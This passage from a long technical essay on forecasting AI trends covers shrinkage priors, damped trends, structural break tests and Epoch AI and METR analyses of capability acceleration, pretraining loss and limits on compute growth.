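The no-change baseline holds the level constant, so its target growth rate is zero. The constant-growth baseline keeps the present rate, so shrinking toward it reduces only the projected change in that rate. If capability gained 14 points this year and a curved trend line implies a gain of 18 next year, moving halfway to constant growth gives 16. A third possible target is an older, slower growth rate. The table shows the effect of moving training compute growth halfway from 5x a year to each target, using a doubling every 20 months as the older rate.

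| Target | Target growth per year | Growth after moving halfway | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant level | 1x | 2.2x | 56x |
| Older growth rate | 1.5x | 2.75x | 160x |
| Constant growth | 5x | 5x | 3,125x |

The weight can come from a prior, a probability distribution that describes the forecaster's view before seeing the data. If the prior is normal, centred on the target, with standard deviation τ, the best weight is

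w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

This is the formula for reconciling two forecasts of one quantity, with the target as the second forecast and τ as its standard error. A small τ means the forecaster trusts the target.

Training datasets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year in the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues. With a standard error of 0.054 and a target of zero, the results are:

| Prior spread τ | Weight w | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
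|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 2.0x | 30x |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 2.3x | 70x |
| No shrinkage | 1 | 2.4x | 80x |

The narrower prior fits the data badly. If it were right, an estimate as far from zero as 0.38 would occur about once in 1,200 cases. The log growth rates of AI indicators range from about 0.1 for chip performance per dollar to 0.7 for training compute, which fits a spread of 0.3 much better. That range probably overstates the right spread slightly, since few analysts track indicators that haven't changed.

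### The Minnesota prior

Economists use shrinkage to forecast many linked series at once. A vector autoregression predicts each series from its own past values and those of all the others, so it has many coefficients. *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Litterman, 1986) used seven series and six past quarters of each, which with a constant gives 43 coefficients per equation. With AI indicators, even a much smaller model can overfit. Four indicators with one past year of each need five coefficients per equation, which is enough to fit five yearly observations perfectly, even if the data were random.

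Economists usually avoid this problem by dropping variables. Litterman keeps them all and shrinks their coefficients. He compares the two approaches in a simulation with six explanatory variables of declining importance. With 13 observations and a lot of noise, ordinary regression on all six has an average squared error of 4.2. Keeping only the most important variable lowers this to 0.9, and shrinkage lowers it to 0.6. Shrinkage still gives 0.8 when the prior's variance is four times the correct value. When the variables explain 97% of the variation, however, the full regression is nearly as accurate as shrinkage. AI trends fit past data closely, as in this second case, but have few observations, as in the first.

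The prior that Doan, Litterman and Sims developed is called the Minnesota prior, after the state where Litterman worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes it as widely used. It centres every equation on a random walk. The coefficient on a series' own latest value has a prior mean of 1, and every other coefficient on past values has a prior mean of 0. Two settings control the standard deviations:

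- own value l periods ago: λ / l
- another series' value l periods ago: θλ / l, rescaled for the two series' units

Litterman's best results came from λ = 0.2 and θ = 0.2. These values give the coefficient on a series' own latest value a standard deviation of 0.2, and the coefficient on another series' latest value a standard deviation of 0.04. The influence of one series on another therefore stays near zero unless the data strongly support a larger effect.

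Litterman tested the method on US data from 1971 to 1975, forecasting one to eight quarters ahead. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of the error from assuming no change.

| Series | Without the prior | With the prior, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of national output | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Inflation | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| Unemployment | 1.62 | 0.76 |
| Investment | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| Money supply | 0.91 | 0.26 |

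Without the prior, the model's forecasts of most series were worse than assuming no change, but with the prior, only its investment forecasts were worse. Litterman had picked λ using these results, so he tested the model again on 1976 to 1979. Its inflation forecasts beat those of two commercial forecasting firms at every horizon, but one of the firms did better on unemployment.

The Minnesota prior centres each series on a random walk, but it does not shrink average growth toward zero. Litterman leaves the constant in each equation free, and in a random walk the constant is the drift, the average growth per period. If the series are logarithms of AI indicators, the prior therefore shrinks toward constant growth. When the variables are themselves growth rates, *Large Hybrid Time-Varying Parameter VARs* (2022) sets the prior means to zero but leaves the constants unshrunk, so growth returns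 to its average. A forecaster who wants to shrink average growth toward zero needs to add a prior on the constants.

A separate random walk for each series also lets linked series drift apart. For example, forecast compute could stop matching the product of chips, speed, utilisation and time. One variant, the sum-of-coefficients prior, strengthens the random walks. It favours coefficients that forecast no change for a series that has stayed at one level, so it doesn't keep linked series together. With the prior for the long run, the forecaster names combinations that should stay stable, such as tokens per parameter, and the prior favours coefficients that pull them back after a shock. This suits empirical relations, but the forecaster should impose identities, such as the one for compute, exactly.

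### The damped trend

The damped trend reduces growth more the further ahead the forecast goes. If yₜ is the latest level and b the latest trend, the forecast h periods ahead is

yₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × b

The damping factor φ lies between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the trend continues unchanged, and if φ is 0, the forecast is no change. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, interpret φ as the probability that the present trend lasts through the next period. A trend then lasts φ / (1 − φ) periods on average. If growth averages zero once the trend ends, expected growth h periods ahead is φʰ × b, which is the formula's last term.

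The reconciled growth rate for training compute is 4.02x a year. The table shows this rate damped toward zero growth, then toward the older rate of 1.5x a year. In the second case, damping applies only to growth above 1.5x, much as in a model on Estima's software forum whose growth rate returns to a long-run average.

| Damping factor φ | Average remaining trend | Growth in year five | Five years, toward zero growth | Five years, toward 1.5x a year |
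|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 4.0x | 1,045x | 1,045x |
| 0.95 | 19 years | 2.9x | 390x | 530x |
| 0.9 | 9 years | 2.3x | 170x | 290x |
| 0.8 | 4 years | 1.6x | 42x | 110x |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 1.0x | 4x | 21x |

Damping with a factor φ of 0.8 is a very strong assumption for compute, because it caps total growth at about 260-fold, however far ahead the forecast goes. The 42-fold figure also averages over very different futures. In a third of them, the trend survives all five years and compute grows 1,045-fold.

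Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damping on 1,001 series of sales, economic and population data. They fitted φ to each series, held back the last 6 to 18 observations, and compared the damped forecasts of those observations with forecasts from the same method using a straight-line trend.

| Periods ahead | Average error, damped | Average error, straight line |
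|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All periods | 16.2% | 18.1% |

Damping's advantage over a straight line grew with the forecast horizon because straight lines tended to overshoot, but it came from quarterly and monthly data. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of them, and accuracy was about the same as with a straight line. AI forecasts mostly extend strong yearly trends like these.

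Damping was more common in the M3 forecasting competition, which had 3,003 series. In the 2009 paper, Gardner and McKenzie find a φ below 1 in 84% of them, or 70% with a different way of setting the starting values. For yearly series, the figures are 71% and 57%. The damped trend had an average error of 13.6% in that competition. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) reports that only one method has beaten it in a published comparison. That method, Theta, is equivalent to smoothing the level and adding half the fitted trend.

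Halving the trend is crude, but other evidence also supports damping it. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, list damping first among their five principles and propose a simple method that also halves the trend, a fraction they call arbitrary. *Forecasting* (2020), a review, reports that no-change forecasts did very well on yearly data in a tourism competition. Halving the log growth rate of compute would reduce growth from 4.02x to 2.0x a year, or 32-fold over five years.

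These tests don't show which damping factor to use for AI, because Gardner and McKenzie damped trends in the original units, and a φ fitted in those units does not carry over to logarithms. In the original units, a straight line adds the same amount every period. If compute rose from 1 unit to 5 last year, that line reaches 25 after five more years, which is fivefold growth, while a straight line on a log scale gives 3,125-fold growth. Gardner and McKenzie call exponential trends "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting, which is a reason to consider damping AI trends.

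### Keeping shrunken rates coherent

Suppose a set of log growth rates b and a set of targets m both satisfy the linear constraints, so that U′b = 0 and U′m = 0. Using one weight for every indicator gives

U′(wb + (1 − w)m) = wU′b + (1 − w)U′m = 0

The shrunken rates are therefore coherent too. A target of zero growth always satisfies the constraints. Older growth rates can also serve as the target, but only if they are consistent with one another, so a forecaster should take them from the same models and years or reconcile them first. Multiplying every log growth rate by the same damping factor in a given year also preserves the constraints.

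Shrinking the growth rates by different weights usually makes the projections inconsistent with one another. The second row of the table applies a weight of 0.8 to all four growth rates. The third row halves only the growth rate of training time, because developers are unlikely to keep lengthening their training runs.

| Treatment | Chip speed | Number of chips | Training time | Compute | Product of the three parts |
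|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciled rates | 1.42x | 1.78x | 1.59x | 4.02x | 4.02x |
| Weight of 0.8 for all | 1.32x | 1.59x | 1.45x | 3.04x | 3.04x |
| Weight of 0.5 for time only | 1.42x | 1.78x | 1.26x | 4.02x | 3.19x |
| Third row, reconciled again | 1.43x | 1.94x | 1.35x | 3.77x | 3.77x |

Reconciling the third row using the original variances undoes nearly a third of the shrinkage. It also raises growth in the number of chips to 1.94x, although there was no reason to expect developers to buy more of them.

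Part of this comes from using the wrong variances. Once the forecaster has combined an estimate with a prior, its error variance falls from s² to ws², so the second step should adjust it less. Shrinking the original estimates and then reconciling with these smaller variances gives the same answer as a joint calculation, which minimises

(z − b)′W⁻¹(z − b) + (z − m)′T⁻¹(z − m), subject to U′z = 0

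Here T is the covariance matrix of the prior, and b need not be coherent. In the example, the formula gives growth of 1.43x for speed, 1.96x for chips, 1.32x for time and 3.71x for compute. More of the shrinkage in training time now remains, but growth in the number of chips is even higher. This is because the formula treats measured compute growth as evidence about the future, so it compensates for the lost training time with growth in other factors.

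A forecaster who expects training runs to stop getting longer and sees no reason for developers to buy extra chips should hold the three parts fixed and let compute growth fall to 3.19x. Formal joint methods don't settle this choice. Møller and colleagues also combine shrinkage with reconciliation, but their priors are on the reconciliation weights and the error covariance, not the growth rates.

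Shrinking every growth rate by the same weight can still leave the forecasts inconsistent when a constraint is non-linear. In the earlier invented example, where training compute doubles each year and inference compute triples, halving the log growth of each over three years gives 57 units for training and 52 for inference. These add up to 109, but halving the log growth of the total gives 114. The forecaster has to reconcile the forecasts after shrinking them or calculate the total from its parts. Ceilings that define a convex region are easier to handle because if the forecast and the target both satisfy one, so does any weighted average of them.

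### A prior on the date of the slowdown

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla (2022) shrank the growth rate of training compute toward an older, slower rate in a projection for Epoch AI, which the compute-based forecast of dataset size uses. They found that training compute had doubled about every 6 months since 2010, or 4x a year, compared with about every 20 months before that. Spending on compute can't outgrow the economy for many years, so they assumed that growth would return to the slower rate and put a prior on when it would.

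| Scenario | Weight | Time for computing costs to fall tenfold | Fast growth lasts until about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 0.75 | 12 years | 2030 |
| Middle of the road | 0.20 | 7 years | 2034 |
| Bullish | 0.05 | 4 years | 2040 |

Each scenario is a distribution of dates, and the prior is a mixture of the three. For each of 10,000 simulated paths, Besiroglu and colleagues drew a reversion date R, re-estimated the two growth rates from resampled data and combined them:

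g(t) = g_fast^w(t) × g_slow^(1 − w(t))

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

The weight on fast growth starts at 1 in 2022 and falls slowly at first. Besiroglu and colleagues say it reaches one half at the reversion date, R, but their formula gives 0.61. If R is 2030, compute would still be growing about 2.4x a year then, well above the older trend of 1.5x, and the weight wouldn't reach one half until 2031.

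The projection's median was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2025 and 4.7 × 10²⁸ for 2030. The next table compares this median with the two largest known runs since then. Each yearly figure is treated as the value on 1 January, with steady growth assumed in between.

| Largest known run | Actual compute (FLOP) | Projected median | Actual ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 |
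| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 |

The projection was too low for Grok 4, which exceeded even the top of the interval, about 3 × 10²⁶, but it was close for Astra. If the yearly figures refer to a later date in the year, both runs were further above the median. A miss of 1.4x is very good for a forecast made four years earlier, though the pause between record runs helped, because a larger run in early 2026 would have made the projection look worse.

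This record is weak evidence about the prior on the slowdown. Growth of 4x a year from the projection's own 2025 median would give about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026, which is also close to Astra. The median path still grows 3.6x a year between 2025 and 2030, so it has hardly begun to slow. By 2030 the interval runs from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which includes both a continuation of 5x annual growth from Astra and an immediate fall to 1.5x.

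The hardware assumptions are easier to judge. On Epoch AI's latest estimate, chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, or a tenfold fall in cost every 5.8 years. That rate lies between the middle and bullish scenarios, which together had a weight of only 0.25. Besiroglu and colleagues described their results as projections of past trends, not as their best overall guess, but the prior would need more weight on the later dates if it were reused today.

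### Whether to damp AI trends

Straight-line trends have often overshot in business and economic data, and compute faces limits on chips and spending that mostly did not apply to those series. Gardner quotes a writer who reviewed 30 years of forecasts for new technologies and products, found mostly over-forecasting, and advised readers to damp any trend they were given.

Damping requires a reason to expect slower growth, and uncertainty alone is not one. If growth is as likely to speed up as to slow down, the central forecast should stay where it is and the interval should widen. The limits provide a reason to damp compute forecasts, but the case is weaker for capability, because AI may speed up the research that improves it. A forecaster who foresaw that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 6 to 14 points a year, but shrank the new rate halfway back to the old one, would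 have projected about 153 for June 2026, when the record was 162.

Heavy damping also has a poor record on strong trends. Gardner and McKenzie describe a commercial system that damped every series and produced some extremely large errors, with forecasts far below the actual values when a trend was strong. Gardner accepts that the damped trend method can underestimate growth in such series. He also knows of no evidence for damping toward a long-term trend, because a lasting change at first looks like a short-term departure. For example, a forecaster in the early 2010s who damped compute growth toward the 20-month doubling would have been wrong for more than a decade.

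For compute, the growth rate of the chip stock is a better target than zero growth or the old trend, because growth in the largest runs must fall to that rate once they can't take a larger share of the world's chips. Damping growth of 4.02x a year toward 2.6x with a factor of 0.8 gives about 380-fold growth over five years, nine times the result of damping toward zero growth.

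## Detecting a change of trend

The decision to damp a recent growth rate depends partly on whether the rate marks a structural break, which is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, or in the relation between two indicators. A few unusually good models can look like a structural break on a chart, especially in the first months.

### Break tests and penalties

In the discussion under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, which compares a single straight line with a bent one, a reader objects that the bent line will always fit better because it has an extra parameter. The objection is correct, so any comparison has to allow for the number of parameters. The standard break test does this with the ratio

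F = [(S₁ − S₂) / q] / [S₂ / (n − k)]

Here S₁ is the sum of squared misses from one line, S₂ is the sum from two lines, q is the number of extra parameters, n is the number of data points and k is the number of parameters in the two-line fit. If nothing changed, F is usually near 1. The usual tables for F assume that the forecaster chose the break date in advance. Someone who tries every date and keeps the best needs a larger F, because one date may fit well by chance.

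The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead adds a penalty for each parameter, and the curve with the lowest value wins:

BIC = n ln(S / n) + k ln(n)

The table shows the results of applying this method to the 18 models that set an overall record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, using scores from Epoch AI. The two lines don't have to join at the break, so the level can jump there.

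| Curve | Parameters | Sum of squared misses | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 167 | 46 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 89 | 38 |
| Two lines, split at o1-mini | 5, counting the break date | 19 | 16 |

The F-statistic is about 53, while a break on a date chosen in advance would be significant above 3.7. Both measures strongly favour a break, but they assume that the misses are independent, which is doubtful for records, since each must exceed the last. Neither shows whether the level, the slope or both changed.

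### Expanding-window backtests

A curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly. An expanding-window backtest measures forecast accuracy directly. The forecaster fits each curve to the data up to some date, scores its predictions against later data, then adds one more observation and repeats.

For example, a forecaster at the end of June 2025 would have had ten of the records above. One line through all ten misses the four records of the next six months by 2.4 points (root mean square). A line through the five reasoning models alone misses them by 1.6 points. This example makes both lines look a little more accurate than they would have been, because it uses scores from September 2026. Epoch AI estimates all models' scores together, so benchmark results from after June 2025 have influenced the scores of models released before then.

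### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) ran such a backtest on four measures of capability. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50%-success time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several sets of competition and research problems, using the same kind of model as the ECI. The fourth was a similar index for WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

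Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the equations, t is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one bend if BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
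| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

The first fits used at least four or five data points per curve, with data up to June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for the time horizon. Epoch AI measured forecast errors over several periods but chose six months as the main one in advance, because it was long enough to be a real forecast and short enough for the limited history. It also prepared the data in four ways. One used only releases that set a record, and another used the main numbered models of three large developers. The other two used the best score available on each day, because a burst of small releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

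To check how secure each winner was, Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time or, for daily data, a block of 10% of the days. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these repeats joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well on each of these measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. But it has only about a year of scores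 from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real break.

The evidence against a single line is good, though weaker than the number of fits suggests. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains only three full, non-overlapping six-month periods, so many of the scored forecasts were about the same few models. Hindsight also helped the winning curve. A backtest keeps later data out of the fitted parameters, but Epoch AI chose which curves to test in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had mattered. Few forecasters in mid-2024 would have included that split.

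### The slope of the ECI frontier

Epoch AI's line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line was also already 4.7 points higher when o1-mini came out in September 2024, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

The evidence for the jump is stronger than the evidence for the change in slope. The 6-point rate comes from ten models, and GPT-4 is almost a year older than the other nine. Without it, the non-reasoning slope rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, and the reasoning slope is 1.3 times as steep as the non-reasoning slope instead of 2.2 times. The other nine models lie close to a straight line, and GPT-4 is about 10 points above that line extended back to March 2023. The older rate may therefore average two periods, one in which other developers caught up with an exceptional model and one in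 which the frontier rose at nearly 11 points a year. Leaving out GPT-4 would be hard to justify, since it was the best model of its time. The April study's leave-one-out check doesn't settle the matter, because it tested which curve forecast best and the study also had GPT-3.5 to constrain the early part of the trend.

The date of a break also depends on the type of curve fitted. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the ECI frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If the fitted line could change slope but not jump, it would have had to steepen early to reach the later scores.

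A frontier can also change slope because a different company takes the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier, and that Anthropic had its own acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then 23 points a year to Claude Fable 5. The second rate covers less than seven months. On this reading, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations. The rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is AI-assisted research.

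dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal scores and got a good fit from a jump at the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR's own estimate of the speedup, 1.9 times, is not far away. A jump happens once, whereas a steeper slope adds more every year, so even a moderate disagreement about how to divide the change matters for a long forecast.

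### The time-horizon trend

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months for models released from 2019 onwards. It noted that the doubling time might have been three to five months since 2024, but it had only six models from that period. METR's current version, Time Horizon 1.1, uses the same method with more tasks. In the revised data, the horizon doubled about every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for those released in 2025 alone. This raises the estimated growth from 3.3x a year to about 8x or 16x, depending on the period.

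Much of the difference between doubling times of seven and four months comes from the choice of years, since the longer period includes the older, slower trend. The doubling time seems fairly insensitive to how METR handles human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

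An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause such an error. Those people would finish faster than a typical worker, so METR would record long tasks as too short and the recent trend would look too slow.

### The fall in pretraining loss

Most evidence of a break comes from tests run on models after all their training. Pretraining loss measures a model at an earlier stage, before reinforcement learning. It measures how poorly the model predicts each next token, on average, in text it has not seen. Developers also call it log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.76 (in natural logarithms) corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1, which means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

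In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported log-perplexity for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The lines fit best with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

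The factor of seven depends heavily on how slow the first period was, and loss did not fall steadily in that period. OpenAI puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. That fall of 0.08 took at most 15 months, which is at least three times as fast as the fitted rate. Loss then barely moved for two years. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining in those years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the fast decline is catching up and will not last. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation.

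Measurement problems could also have made the trend look flatter in the first period. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress since GPT-4. However, a tokenizer change in 2024 could not explain the fall in 2026.

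How sharp the break appears also depends on the scale used. Loss cannot fall to zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how high the floor is. The closer the floor is to the loss of today's models, the larger the recent gains are as a share of the reduction that was still possible. A forecaster who measured loss as a distance from the floor would therefore find an even sharper break.

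### Loss as a measure of capability

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December and objected to using loss alone to set limits on AI development. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a model's ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

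| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate loss more easily than other measures once a limit depended on loss.

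The trends in the two indicators changed at different times. In 2024 capability sped up while OpenAI's loss stood still, and in 2026 the loss trend sped up without a matching change in the ECI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the second mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

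Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how much progress does not show up in loss. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that ECI scores at a fixed loss rise 52% as fast as they do at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress would then come from outside pretraining, although the share may differ for the leading companies' models.

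### Whether agreement is independent evidence

Three of Epoch AI's four measures agreed that capability had accelerated, but they are far from three separate experiments. They score many of the same models, so one exceptional model raises all of them. If each indicator's errors have a correlation of ρ with those of every other, m indicators are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, three indicators are worth 1.15. The benchmarks overlap as well. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration by itself, is one of the many benchmarks in the ECI, which did.

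The three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can use such tasks directly for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Naam makes a stronger version of this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reports that the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend predicted. Four months is short, and tasks that employees choose to give to AI differ from a fixed test, but these data are valuable because they have so little in common with the benchmarks.

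So the agreement is good evidence that models improved faster at checkable tasks after 2024, but weak evidence about other work. Pretraining loss is a more independent measure because it involves no benchmark questions and no reinforcement learning. That also makes it a narrower measure, so it does not contradict the benchmarks that the loss did not start falling faster in 2024.

### Curves that fit alike and then diverge

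A forecaster who finds evidence of a break still has to choose which curve to extend. The table shows four curves fitted to the 13 models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, that set records among reasoning models. Each curve is extended for two years. The slowing curve rises with the square root of the time since GPT-4's release. The hyperbola becomes infinite at the start of 2030, a date chosen for illustration.

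| Curve | Typical miss on the 13 models | ECI in June 2027 | ECI in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 1.2 points | 172 | 182 |
| Straight line | 1.1 points | 176 | 190 |
| Quadratic | 1.0 points | 180 | 201 |
| Hyperbola | 1.1 points | 193 | 259 |

All four curves miss past scores by about 1 point, but by June 2028 the highest forecast is 77 points above the lowest, which is more than five years of progress at the present rate. The curves are similar over the past because the 13 models cover only 21 months, and any gentle curve is close to a straight line over that period. The forecasts extend two years ahead, which is longer than the period the models cover.

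The quadratic fits slightly better than the line, as it must with its extra parameter, but the improvement is too small to count as evidence of acceleration. A 95% interval for its curvature includes both slowing and rapid acceleration. That uncertainty alone gives a range of 179 to 222 for the index in June 2028.

New records will distinguish some of these curves sooner than others. The hyperbola is 17 points above the line by June 2027, so one more year should be enough to confirm it or rule it out. The quadratic and the line differ by only 2 points in December 2026 and 4 points in June 2027. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide, so a forecaster may need well over a year of new models to tell steady progress from mild acceleration.

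## What a change of trend does to consistent projections

A structural break in one indicator can distort the forecasts of every indicator linked to it. The right response depends on what has changed.

The growth rate of one series can change while its relationships to the others still hold. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 but has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024. This change doesn't affect the identity for training compute, so a forecaster can revise the chip forecast and recalculate whatever depends on it. It is hard, however, to tell a lasting slowdown from a pause. Growth in chip sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence for this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

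In other cases the relation between two series changes. According to Transformer, each of OpenAI's GPT models before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times as large as the previous one, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. GPT-5 broke the pattern but was still more capable than its predecessors. Reconciling good forecasts with an equation fitted to the earlier models would have made the forecasts worse.

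An indicator can also stop measuring what it used to, as dataset size did once models generated much of their own training text. The same may be happening to the size of the largest known training run. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the model trained with the most compute. Developers may have paused scaling up their training runs, or they may have published too little for outsiders to notice a larger one.

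### The limit on training time

Some changes of trend are foreseeable because their causes are known. The 1.4x annual growth in training time should stop when training runs last about nine months, a limit that Epoch AI derives from a trade-off over when to start a run.

Suppose a developer has to finish training by a fixed date D and can choose the starting date s. Starting later gives it better chips and algorithms, whose combined efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, but leaves less time to use them. The effective compute of the finished model is proportional to

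e^(gs) × (D − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives a best run length, D − s, of 1/g. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a forum post that disputes the theory, gets 42.6 months from hardware progress alone, where g is 0.281 a year. Epoch AI also includes algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. Faster progress makes the best run shorter, so if algorithms improved 6x a year, it would last less than six months.

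Epoch AI expects training time to reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Its earlier analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, assumed a limit of one year and put the date at March 2029. It estimated that training compute would grow 3.2x a year after that instead of 4.8x, unless developers added chips faster.

Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. If their length grows 1.4x a year and reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, it would have been 4.4 months in May 2025. But Epoch AI has also cited reports that training time settled at around two months.

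### Longer lead times

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates the lead time from planning a project to deploying its model for each scale of investment in compute.

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
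| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. This slows growth because investors usually want to see the returns from one stage before they pay for the next. In 2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. If that growth continued, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5x a year.

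The estimate covers companies' whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if companies used more of it for training. Lead times are also uncertain. xAI, for example, built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

Construction plans can reveal a slowdown before it appears in the data. Epoch AI's list of planned data centers shows none exceeding Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100 equivalents until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion is then due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. On this schedule, the record for a single site would grow about 2.2x a year, down from 3.3x. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so developers have little time to add an unplanned site before 2028.

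### How one outdated forecast spreads

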